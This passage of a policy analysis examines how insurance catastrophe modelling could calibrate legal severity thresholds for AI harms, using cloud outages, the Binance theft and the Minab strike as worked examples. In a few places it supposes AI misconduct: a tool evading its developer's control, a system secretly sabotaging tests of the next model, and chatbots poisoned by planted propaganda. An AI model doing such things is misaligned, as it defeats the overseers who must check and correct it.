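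The ransomware example uses invented numbers. Ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000. If 5% succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected annual loss is $50 million. If AI raises the number of gangs to 15, the attempts per gang to 250 and the success rate to 8%, the expected loss triples to $150 million. The baseline is already very uncertain, ranging from about $2 million with the low values for both gangs and attempts to $500 million with both high values.

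None of these figures bears directly on a severity threshold. Each victim in the ransomware model has at most $50 million in yearly revenue, so an attack on one is unlikely to cost anywhere near $1 billion. A yearly total above $1 billion would come from thousands of separate incidents, which California and New York law would probably not add together.

The spread of losses the model produces shows how unsure the experts are about the average loss, though a reader could easily mistake it for an exceedance curve. If 5% of the simulated results are above $400 million, the experts' answers imply a 5% chance that the long-run average is above that amount. The chance of losing more than $400 million in a particular year could be quite different.

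Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They expect the damage per attack to have a heavy tail, doubt that experts can account for it intuitively, and suggest modelling it separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint their disagreements, which seems a good enough reason to publish.

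Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a similar formula to look for capability thresholds that every developer could share. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Using the $500 billion estimate, an AI model that increased cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion in costs a year, five times California's threshold, even if no single incident came close to it. Anterola and colleagues recognise this mismatch and treat the $500 billion as a rough anchor. The estimate also includes spending on defence, which the law doesn't count.

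The researchers chose the remaining numbers themselves as illustrations, including the share of attacks of each type and how much more harm a model does when anyone can download it. They found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support any number, but their method still helped by showing which evidence was missing.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to what a severity threshold needs. In this survey, 272 experts estimated how likely AI harms of different sizes, from negligible to catastrophic, were over five years. But the financial scale omits losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts, so an expert who expected a $30 billion disaster had no accurate level to choose.

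### Dark Speculation

If nobody has tried an attack, there is no baseline to multiply. Carpenter and colleagues designed the approach in *Dark Speculation* for such cases. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. Writing a detailed scenario moves a disaster from the third group to the second.

In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people use before the subway closes. The example gives the number of people exposed but not the number who die. The death toll would be 50, almost exactly the legal threshold, if the agent killed 1% of them, and 1,000 if it killed 20%.

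An agency would write a scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate its yearly probability and its cost. The agency would add the result to a running total, publish both, and write another scenario. The total treats losses as a compound Poisson process (disasters arriving at a steady average rate, each with its own random loss), so each kind of disaster adds its yearly rate times its average cost to the total.

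Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who relies on past events will report too low a total. If the analyst would have thought of a scenario anyway with probability π, the average shortfall is

(1 − π) × yearly rate × average loss.

Suppose underwriters think the subway attack has a one in 500 chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion. It then adds $40 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of the attack unaided would underestimate that loss by $30 million on average.

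This result is weaker than it looks because it measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the real chance were one in 50,000, the attack would add only $400,000 a year, and an analyst who had ignored it would be closer to the truth than the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the underwriters' figures but assume that these average out to zero, which would not be true of errors that all the underwriters share.

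Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to counter exaggeration. Someone who has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to find it likely, while an underwriter can read it with detachment and give it a tiny probability. But mathematically, the separation works only if the underwriters' errors get smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters. Carpenter and colleagues do consider the case where the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, and find that speculation could then trigger an unjustified ban.

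The model also assumes that losses have a finite average, but some of the power laws fitted to epidemics and cyber losses have none. It treats disasters as independent, although one successful method of attack often leads to several attacks. Carpenter and colleagues say that a more complicated model could handle these links. They are less sure what to do about an AI system that deliberately chooses harms nobody has imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for people to learn from each other.

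The total leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined, no matter how many scenarios the agency writes. An analyst who has worked through 200 scenarios may even become overconfident that few possibilities remain.

### A data call for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the US government run an AI version of the Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise, in which insurers estimate their losses from an invented attack. The proposal came after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called leading banks together to discuss the dangers of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The Treasury's 2026 scenario does not involve AI.

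They see three benefits. Detailed scenarios would help officials plan countermeasures, even if the loss estimates were poor. Insurers have actuaries and computing power that war-gamers lack. And repeating the exercise every year would build skills and working relationships. The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, presumably excluding the time insurers spend on their answers.

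Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI disasters might be global and set off further disasters, so the exercise might have to expand until it barely resembled the current one. They reply that insurers already study the kinds of damage involved, such as damage from a bioweapon or a large cyberattack. They add that people thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, yet insurers now sell cover for it across the United States. The second reply is weaker because that market developed with a federal guarantee that limits insurers' losses, so its growth doesn't show that anyone learned to estimate how often terrorists attack.

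*Dark Speculation* also argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. The Treasury's exercise couldn't do this, because the Treasury never asks insurers how likely the attack is. An AI version would need to add that question, as *Dark Speculation* does.

A direct copy could also understate the loss, because insurers report what they would pay under their policies, and many are now excluding AI. An AI disaster that cost society $300 billion could produce a small total if few policies covered it. The government would need to ask for the economic loss as well. Some firms would gain from a second exercise whatever its quality. For example, the risk analytics company Moody's is developing a commercial tool that sorts insurers' losses into the Treasury's categories.

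### Which parts of a catastrophe model carry over?

AI modellers have the ingredients of a hurricane model (an event set, exposure data, damage functions and event rates) in very different degrees.

The attempts so far have no good event set. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common and removed ones that seemed unrealistic, which makes sense for a first attempt but leaves out new kinds of attack. Their method also works poorly when AI lets people do something they have never done before. If no amateur hackers attack power stations today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by ten still gives zero. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats would need a different approach. Scenario writing can add such attacks to the list, but nobody can tell how much of the full set the list then covers.

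Some of the exposure data needed to model harm from AI already exist. Anyone modelling an AI-assisted epidemic can use the same population and travel data as for a natural one, and cyber modellers record which companies depend on which suppliers. Estimating losses from a fault in a widely used AI model would require a newer kind of record, showing which companies use that model and for what. The use matters because a company that drafts emails with the model would lose far less in an outage than one that runs a warehouse with it.

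Damage functions transfer best to harm from AI, because a blackout costs a factory the same whether a person or an AI system planned it. But they could be wrong if AI makes each attack more damaging, for instance by finding the most valuable data to steal. Murray and colleagues let the damage per attack change with AI. Anterola and colleagues hold it fixed in their main calculations, so their estimates would be too low if attacks became more destructive.

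The event rate is the part of a catastrophe model that transfers least well to harm from AI. Hackers seldom publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, so even the rate of attacks without AI is uncertain. Nobody has data linking scores on a hacking test to the number of real attacks, which is why Murray and colleagues had to ask experts.

### Four reasons the rate may not hold still

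AI models improve quickly, so an estimate of the attack rate can be out of date within months. Murray and colleagues tie their estimates to test scores instead of dates, so a stronger model's score gives a new estimate without another round of interviews. But once a model solves every problem in the test, any stronger model gets the same score and the same estimated risk. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes updating risk estimates continually as models and their uses change. But it has no direct observations of losses or of how likely different harms are, so frequent updates would not show whether its estimates were right.

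Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, though they say the models could include defenders later. This assumption matters a great deal because if AI doubled the number of attempts but also helped defenders halve the chance of success, the expected loss would not change.

The third difficulty is that many people use the same few AI models, so one flaw or one way around a safeguard could raise the risk of many kinds of attack at once. Murray and colleagues' nine separate risk models can't show this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people from the same organisation, recommends statistical methods that link the probabilities of related events. These methods already exist, but using them requires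 estimating how strong the links are. For example, two kinds of attack that each have a 1% yearly chance would both happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years if they were independent, but once in 100 years if the same flaw always caused both.

The fourth difficulty is that safeguards change the rate the modeller is trying to estimate. Murray and colleagues assume attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways around safeguards. They suggest that future versions multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets access. If that chance were 20%, the AI-assisted part of the risk would fall by 80%. Anterola and colleagues already use a similar multiplier for how a developer releases a model, but say it has the weakest evidence of any part of their work.

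A good estimate could also end up looking wrong, as with foiled terrorist plots. If a model predicts five serious attacks a year and a developer responds by adding safeguards, there might be only one. Hurricane modellers don't have this problem, because a forecast doesn't affect how many storms form.

### What nuclear plants and submarines do

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic risk modelling with deterministic tests. A deterministic test checks whether a system can survive a particular failure, however unlikely. An airliner, for instance, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

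The nuclear industry uses both approaches heavily. Regulators require operators to show that a plant could withstand a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a break in a major coolant pipe. Engineers also map thousands of possible accident sequences and estimate how likely each is. This second method gained support after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when equipment failures and human errors combined in a way the list did not cover.

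The US Navy goes furthest in avoiding probability estimates. To certify that a submarine's hull will stay watertight, it accepts only evidence that someone can check, such as measurements and test results, because nobody can verify a probability estimate. Engineers do use probabilities for new technology without a test record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

Touzet and colleagues also want AI developers to combine the two approaches. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove they can't happen. This is a stricter standard than the other industries meet. For example, the take-off test shows that an aircraft can survive losing one engine, but it doesn't prove that the aircraft can't lose two.

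Touzet and colleagues admit that nobody can currently provide such proof of safety for AI. Engineers know the physical laws that govern a reactor, but developers train AI models on data without designing the internal workings. They can't list every way a general-purpose model might fail, and a model may get around a rule that looked secure. The paper therefore calls for research into AI systems that can be proven safe. Until that research succeeds, developers could take a more modest approach and test whether their safeguards hold up against a fixed list of severe attacks. A severity threshold could help them choose the list, and they wouldn't need to know how likely each attack was.

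### How bad and how often

How often AI causes a disaster above a severity threshold depends on the yearly rate of AI-caused events and the share that exceed the threshold. Modellers can often take the share from existing models. Suppose that in a cyber model, 10% of attacks on major cloud providers cost more than $100 billion, and that experts' estimates of how often AI will cause an attack on a major cloud provider range from once in 10 years to once in 1,000. The yearly chance of an AI-caused loss above $100 billion is then between 1% and 0.01%. If better damage data halved the share to 5%, the highest estimate would still be 100 times the lowest.

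The rate of AI-caused events is even harder to estimate than the rate of attacks in general, because it should count only the attacks that would not have happened without AI. Suppose a given type of attack would happen once in 50 years without AI and happens once in 40 years with it. AI then adds one attack every 200 years. If the rate with AI is actually once in 45 years, AI adds one every 450 years. Overestimating the overall rate by about 10% therefore more than doubles the estimate of AI's contribution, and no record of attacks would be long enough to reveal the mistake.

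## Which parts of an AI severity threshold can be calibrated?

The writer of an AI severity threshold must decide what kind of harm counts, what counts as a single event, how much AI must have contributed and how large the harm must be. If the threshold is meant to limit risk as well as describe harm, the writer must also choose a tolerable probability. Insurance practice helps much more with some of these decisions than with others.

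| Part of the threshold | What insurance practice supplies |
|---|---|
| Unit of harm | A method. Modellers can estimate deaths, property damage and lost income separately. |
| Boundary of one event | A method. Contracts define an event by hours, by area or by common cause. |
| Causal link to AI | A useful comparison. Insurers argue about causes constantly, but case by case. |
| The number | A useful comparison. Loss records and models show how often disasters pass any candidate figure. |
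| Tolerated probability | Nothing. Capital rules protect policyholders, and no insurer decides what risk the public should accept. |

To decide which losses belong to the same event, a legislator would probably need a test of common cause as well as a time limit. In October 2025 Amazon's cloud service failed, and part of Microsoft's failed the following week after a mistaken configuration change, according to Actuarial Review, an actuaries' magazine. A rule that only added up all cloud losses within 30 days would count both failures as one event, although they seem to have had separate causes.

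### A cyberattack on a shared cloud provider

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a large cloud provider, and a regulator wants to know whether the damage would pass $1 billion or $100 billion. *Cloud Down* (2018), by Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide, is the best published starting point. It covers 12.4 million American businesses and gives results for providers of different sizes.

The regulator first chooses a unit, in this case economic loss, and then a time window. A window of 30 days (an invented input) is long enough, because in the longest scenario the last customers regain service on day 11 and take up to a week more to recover. The 72 hours that reinsurers typically use for a hurricane would be too short, because in a scenario where service returns between days 3 and 6, the window would close before any customer was back online.

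For each company, Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide estimate

daily loss = daily turnover × share of business done online × gross profit ratio.

They then allow for backup plans and slow recovery. Take a company that loses $1 million a day and has no service for five days. After two days it switches to a backup that cuts the loss by 40%, and once service returns it needs a day to get back to normal, during which the loss falls steadily to zero. Its total loss is

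2 × $1 million + 3 × $0.6 million + ½ × $0.6 million = $4.1 million.

The model assumes that half of companies with less than $1 billion in turnover, and a fifth of larger companies, have no working backup within a week.

The totals below are summed across companies, in billions of dollars. Each central estimate is followed by its 95% range in brackets.

| Provider, ranked by market share | Out for 0.5–1 day | Out for 3–6 days | Out for 5.5–11 days |
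|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 5.9 (3.7–10.5) | 14.7 (11.3–19.0) | 23.8 (18.6–29.7) |
| Third | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | 6.9 (5.3–8.5) | 11.2 (8.6–13.3) |
| Tenth | 0.85 (0.54–1.55) | 2.1 (1.6–2.6) | 3.4 (2.6–4.2) |
| Fifteenth | 0.43 (0.26–0.78) | 1.07 (0.82–1.34) | 1.73 (1.31–2.10) |

Losses from an outage at the largest provider exceed $1 billion even on the low estimate for the shortest outage. Losses from an outage at the fifteenth-largest exceed $1 billion only if it lasts several days. All the estimates are less than a third of $100 billion.

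Losses depend less on how long an outage lasts than on which provider fails. Between the left and right columns, the average outage becomes 11 times as long but the loss only quadruples, because even a short outage leaves companies recovering for days. In a 3–6 day outage, the largest provider's customers lose 14 times as much as those of the fifteenth-largest.

These figures are old, and companies now rely more on the cloud. If the largest provider had twice as many customers of the same kind (an invented input), the 5.5–11 day outage would cost about $48 billion. With five times as many (also invented), it would cost $119 billion, with a range of $93 billion to $148 billion, and would probably pass the upper bar. A 3–6 day outage would fall short, at $74 billion. But wider use of the cloud alone probably couldn't produce a fivefold rise. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide cite a forecast that 37%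 of companies would rely mainly on public cloud infrastructure for at least one task by 2018, so the total number of customers could not triple after that. The largest provider would also have to take customers from its rivals, or each customer would have to lose more per day.

Whether a cloud outage passes the lower threshold of $1 billion depends on the model used. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* estimates that a prolonged failure of a major cloud provider would cost the United States only $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion. The central estimate for a 3–6 day outage at the largest provider is 12 to 27 times higher. The gap is surprising because Eling's model also includes losses that spread from one industry to another, which should raise the total. He attributes the low figure to fairly quick recovery, and warns that assumptions about recovery and disruption can change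 a cyber loss estimate tenfold. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) reports an insured loss of $14.3 billion for a long outage at a leading provider, more than three times the highest central estimate of insured loss in *Cloud Down*.

The unit of harm could change the result more than any of these assumptions. All the losses in the table are lost business income, but California's law counts only damage to property or loss of it. If a court decided that lost income was not property, the total under the law would be zero. Adding a sentence on lost income to the law could therefore help a regulator more than years of refining the recovery model.

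The calculation also does not estimate probability. *Cloud Down* treats lightning, software bugs and hackers alike, and it had little history to draw on. It lists 74 outages at four providers from 2009 to 2015. Twelve lasted half a day or more, and the longest lasted three and a half days. Only two affected all of a provider's regions, both for less than half a day. The record therefore contains no example of any outage in the table. Even if it covers all four providers for all seven years, the absence of such outages is consistent with a yearly chance of up to 10% per provider. Newer evidence is mostly opinion. CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* draws on the judgement of 93 specialists on matters where data were scarce. According to TechIntelPro's summary, they expect outages of more than 72 hours to be rare. None of this evidence separates outages caused by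 attacks that depend on AI from other outages.

A regulator could avoid some of the trouble of estimating losses by setting the threshold in hours of cloud outage instead of dollars. Anyone can check within days how long a provider was down, whereas economists may argue about the cost for years. Investors already accept this kind of measure. Insurance Business' *Parametrix issues largest Cumulus Re cat bond for cloud risks* describes a $35 million catastrophe bond for which the firm Parametrix continuously monitors cloud services and calculates whether the bond pays. However, the threshold would then apply only to cloud outages.

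### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, held several interviews, and sent a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script that emptied the wallets.

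The theft easily passes $1 billion, even after subtracting the funds that were frozen or intercepted. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that the tracing firm TRM Labs followed $6.36 billion across ten blockchains. About $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by November 3, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected tokens by October 31, which shifts the loss from customers to the company. Cryptocurrency should count as property, because California's law covers intangible property. The theft is probably a single incident, because the money was taken in one theft even though the intrusion lasted five months.

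People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. Landymore (2026) treats it as central in an article headlined *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means writing software by giving instructions to AI. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the internal AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

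Whether the theft qualifies under SB 53 depends on the role AI played. The law, as the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one and separately requires reports when such a risk materialises and causes harm. For the theft to qualify, the AI tool would have to run on a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the model would have to contribute materially to the loss. The model would also have to do one of the three things on the law's list, two of which might apply.

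Two parts of the law's definition could cover the theft. The first is an AI tool carrying out a cyberattack or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the hackers told the tool what to do at each step, a human was supervising it, and the law does not specify whose oversight matters. The second is the tool evading the control of its developer or user. Binance's staff had lost control of the tool, but it may have obeyed the hackers. A lawyer could argue that the hackers had become its user, since the law doesn't define "user". On the most natural reading, a $6.3 billion theft in which hackers directed an AI tool falls outside the definition, though that could change if the tool did much of the work unsupervised.

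### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

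AI's role in the strike is disputed. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes, that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven, a targeting system, included it among the recommended targets. They also said that some personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school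 strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

The deaths are about three times the legal figure of 50. Two missiles hit one school, which most people would call one incident. As with Binance, the other conditions are harder to judge. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

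If a frontier model did contribute, the question would again be whether it acted without meaningful human oversight. A human decision would normally count as oversight. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and a critic could argue that someone who approves a list in minutes is not exercising meaningful oversight. A defender could reply that officers remained free to reject any target. The law has no minimum review time or other test that would resolve this disagreement.

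The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which would make it unlawful. But this is not a court judgement, and the Pentagon's conclusions are unknown. Whether the deaths count under an AI law could therefore depend on a question about the laws of war that has nothing to do with AI. Gomez and colleagues met a similar problem when they tested their escalation framework on Israel's reported use of AI to select targets. Their framework has no military exclusion of its own but applies those in existing regulation, so the case was excluded before anyone assessed the harm.

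Both events would exceed the legal figures even if those were doubled, so their status depends on who or what was in control. Insurers can offer only a comparison on that question, because they will have much the same argument over policies that exclude losses "arising out of" AI.

### One bar or several?

With a single threshold, a regulator has to treat a harm just below it as nothing and a harm just above it as a catastrophe. If the threshold is $1 billion and crossing it means halting work on a model, a developer might have to stop because the model could help someone shut down the largest cloud provider for a day. If the threshold is $100 billion, no outage in *Cloud Down* reaches it, so a developer could leave such attacks out of its safety framework.

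A threshold that is too low uses up scarce specialists, delays useful products and leads people to ignore alarms. If it is too high, warnings go unexamined, and the first event anyone studies may be a disaster. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what crossing the threshold requires, since a needless report wastes a few days of work but a needless halt could cost a company billions of dollars.

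It would therefore make sense to set a separate bar for each duty. In the simplest cost-benefit calculation, a duty is worthwhile when

size of loss > cost of the duty / reduction in the chance of that loss.

The table applies this rule to three duties. All the costs and reductions are invented.

| Duty | Cost | Reduction in the chance of disaster | Worthwhile for losses above |
|---|---|---|---|
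| Report to a regulator | $100,000 | 0.1 percentage points | $100 million |
| Outside review | $10 million | 1 percentage point | $1 billion |
| Halt | $2 billion | 2 percentage points | $100 billion |

These inputs were chosen to produce familiar figures. If a halt cost $10 billion, its threshold would rise to $500 billion. The reductions in probability are the hardest inputs to estimate, for the same reasons that AI event rates are hard to estimate. Even so, people using the calculation have to argue about what a duty costs and achieves, which seems more productive than arguing about whether $1 billion sounds catastrophic.

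Financial regulators already set low thresholds for light duties. Under the European Union's rules on digital resilience, banks and other financial firms assess a computer failure against several measures. Gomez and colleagues list some of them: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states, or more than €100,000 in losses. The loss threshold is thousands of times lower than California's $1 billion. Firms must also combine failures that share a root cause, which California's law does not require.

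Some reporting duties need no numerical threshold. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, because waiting for a death toll would delay the response. Gomez and colleagues propose similar treatment for AI systems that help with weapons of mass destruction, for stolen model weights and for loss of control by the developer. Their framework sorts all other cases by whether they need international coordination, an alert or no international response.

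Anthropic already varies its duties according to what a model can do, not the size of the harm. For models that help novices make known weapons, it promises to maintain its existing safeguards. For models that can automate AI research, it also promises to publish a risk report and have at least one disinterested outside expert review it. It recommends more demanding standards for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

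Each extra tier adds a threshold to negotiate, and a company facing a halt still has an incentive to argue that the likely loss falls just below the threshold, at $90 billion for example. But tiers reduce the damage from estimation errors. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of two, as cyber estimates easily can be, the company will usually end up one tier too high or too low. With a single threshold, the same error could decide whether the company faces a halt or nothing.

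### Harms that a loss total misses

Any threshold based on the deaths or damage from one event will miss harm that has no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that the chatbot caused these signs, and many of these people would have been ill anyway. But if it made even a small share of them worse, the total harm could be large without any single incident. Gomez and colleagues call such problems standing conditions. They would never trigger a rule that requires an incident, and would permanently trigger one that requires only their presence.

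One proposal is to copy banks, which monitor fraud against a normal level and investigate when it rises too far. An AI developer would track the share of users showing signs of distress and report a sudden or lasting increase. This resembles an insurer's aggregate exceedance curve for a year's losses. Such monitoring would need enough data to establish what is normal, and shared definitions, because each company currently measures something slightly different.

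Political harm is harder to calibrate. A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites published propaganda partly so that AI developers would train their models on it, and an audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated its claims a third of the time. Nobody died, and no property was damaged. A modeller could count the false answers, but converting them to dollars would mean putting a price on a fair election, which insurers have no experience of doing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, and calls its approach there exploratory.

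A loss total also misses events that do no damage themselves but make a later disaster more likely. Suppose an AI system secretly sabotages the tests that a company will use on its next model, and this raises the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people from 1% to 2% (invented numbers). The sabotage adds 100,000 expected deaths but kills nobody when it happens. A regulator could set the threshold in expected deaths, but the figure would depend on the increase in probability, which nobody could measure. A company that doubted the estimate could put the increase at 0.01 percentage points and report 1,000 expected deaths instead.

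### The case for words

These gaps are a good reason to define some severe harms in words. Anthropic can include sabotage and "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" in its policy because it does not have to express them in deaths or dollars. Verbal definitions also discourage companies from designing their estimates to land just below a figure, and they keep attention on harms that are hard to count. Gomez and colleagues warn that numerical thresholds favour property damage and casualties over diffuse harms, including those that fall mostly on marginalised groups. They also warn that choosing where to set a threshold is a value judgement.

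The weakness is that someone has to interpret the words, and companies usually interpret their own policies. Laws can be vague too. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious harm to a person's health", but developers have no agreed way of telling from their data when harm is serious. Someone at a company who wanted to avoid a burdensome duty could decide that a harm was regrettable but not fundamental, and an outside reviewer would have little basis for disputing that judgement.

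Worked examples would make a verbal definition easier to enforce. A regulator could publish a dozen short cases, such as a hijacked tool used in a theft or a week without card payments, and state which count and why. Reviewers could then compare a new event with the most similar case, as judges do with precedents. The Binance theft and the Minab strike would be useful cases because including them would require the regulator to decide what counts as meaningful oversight before the next dispute.
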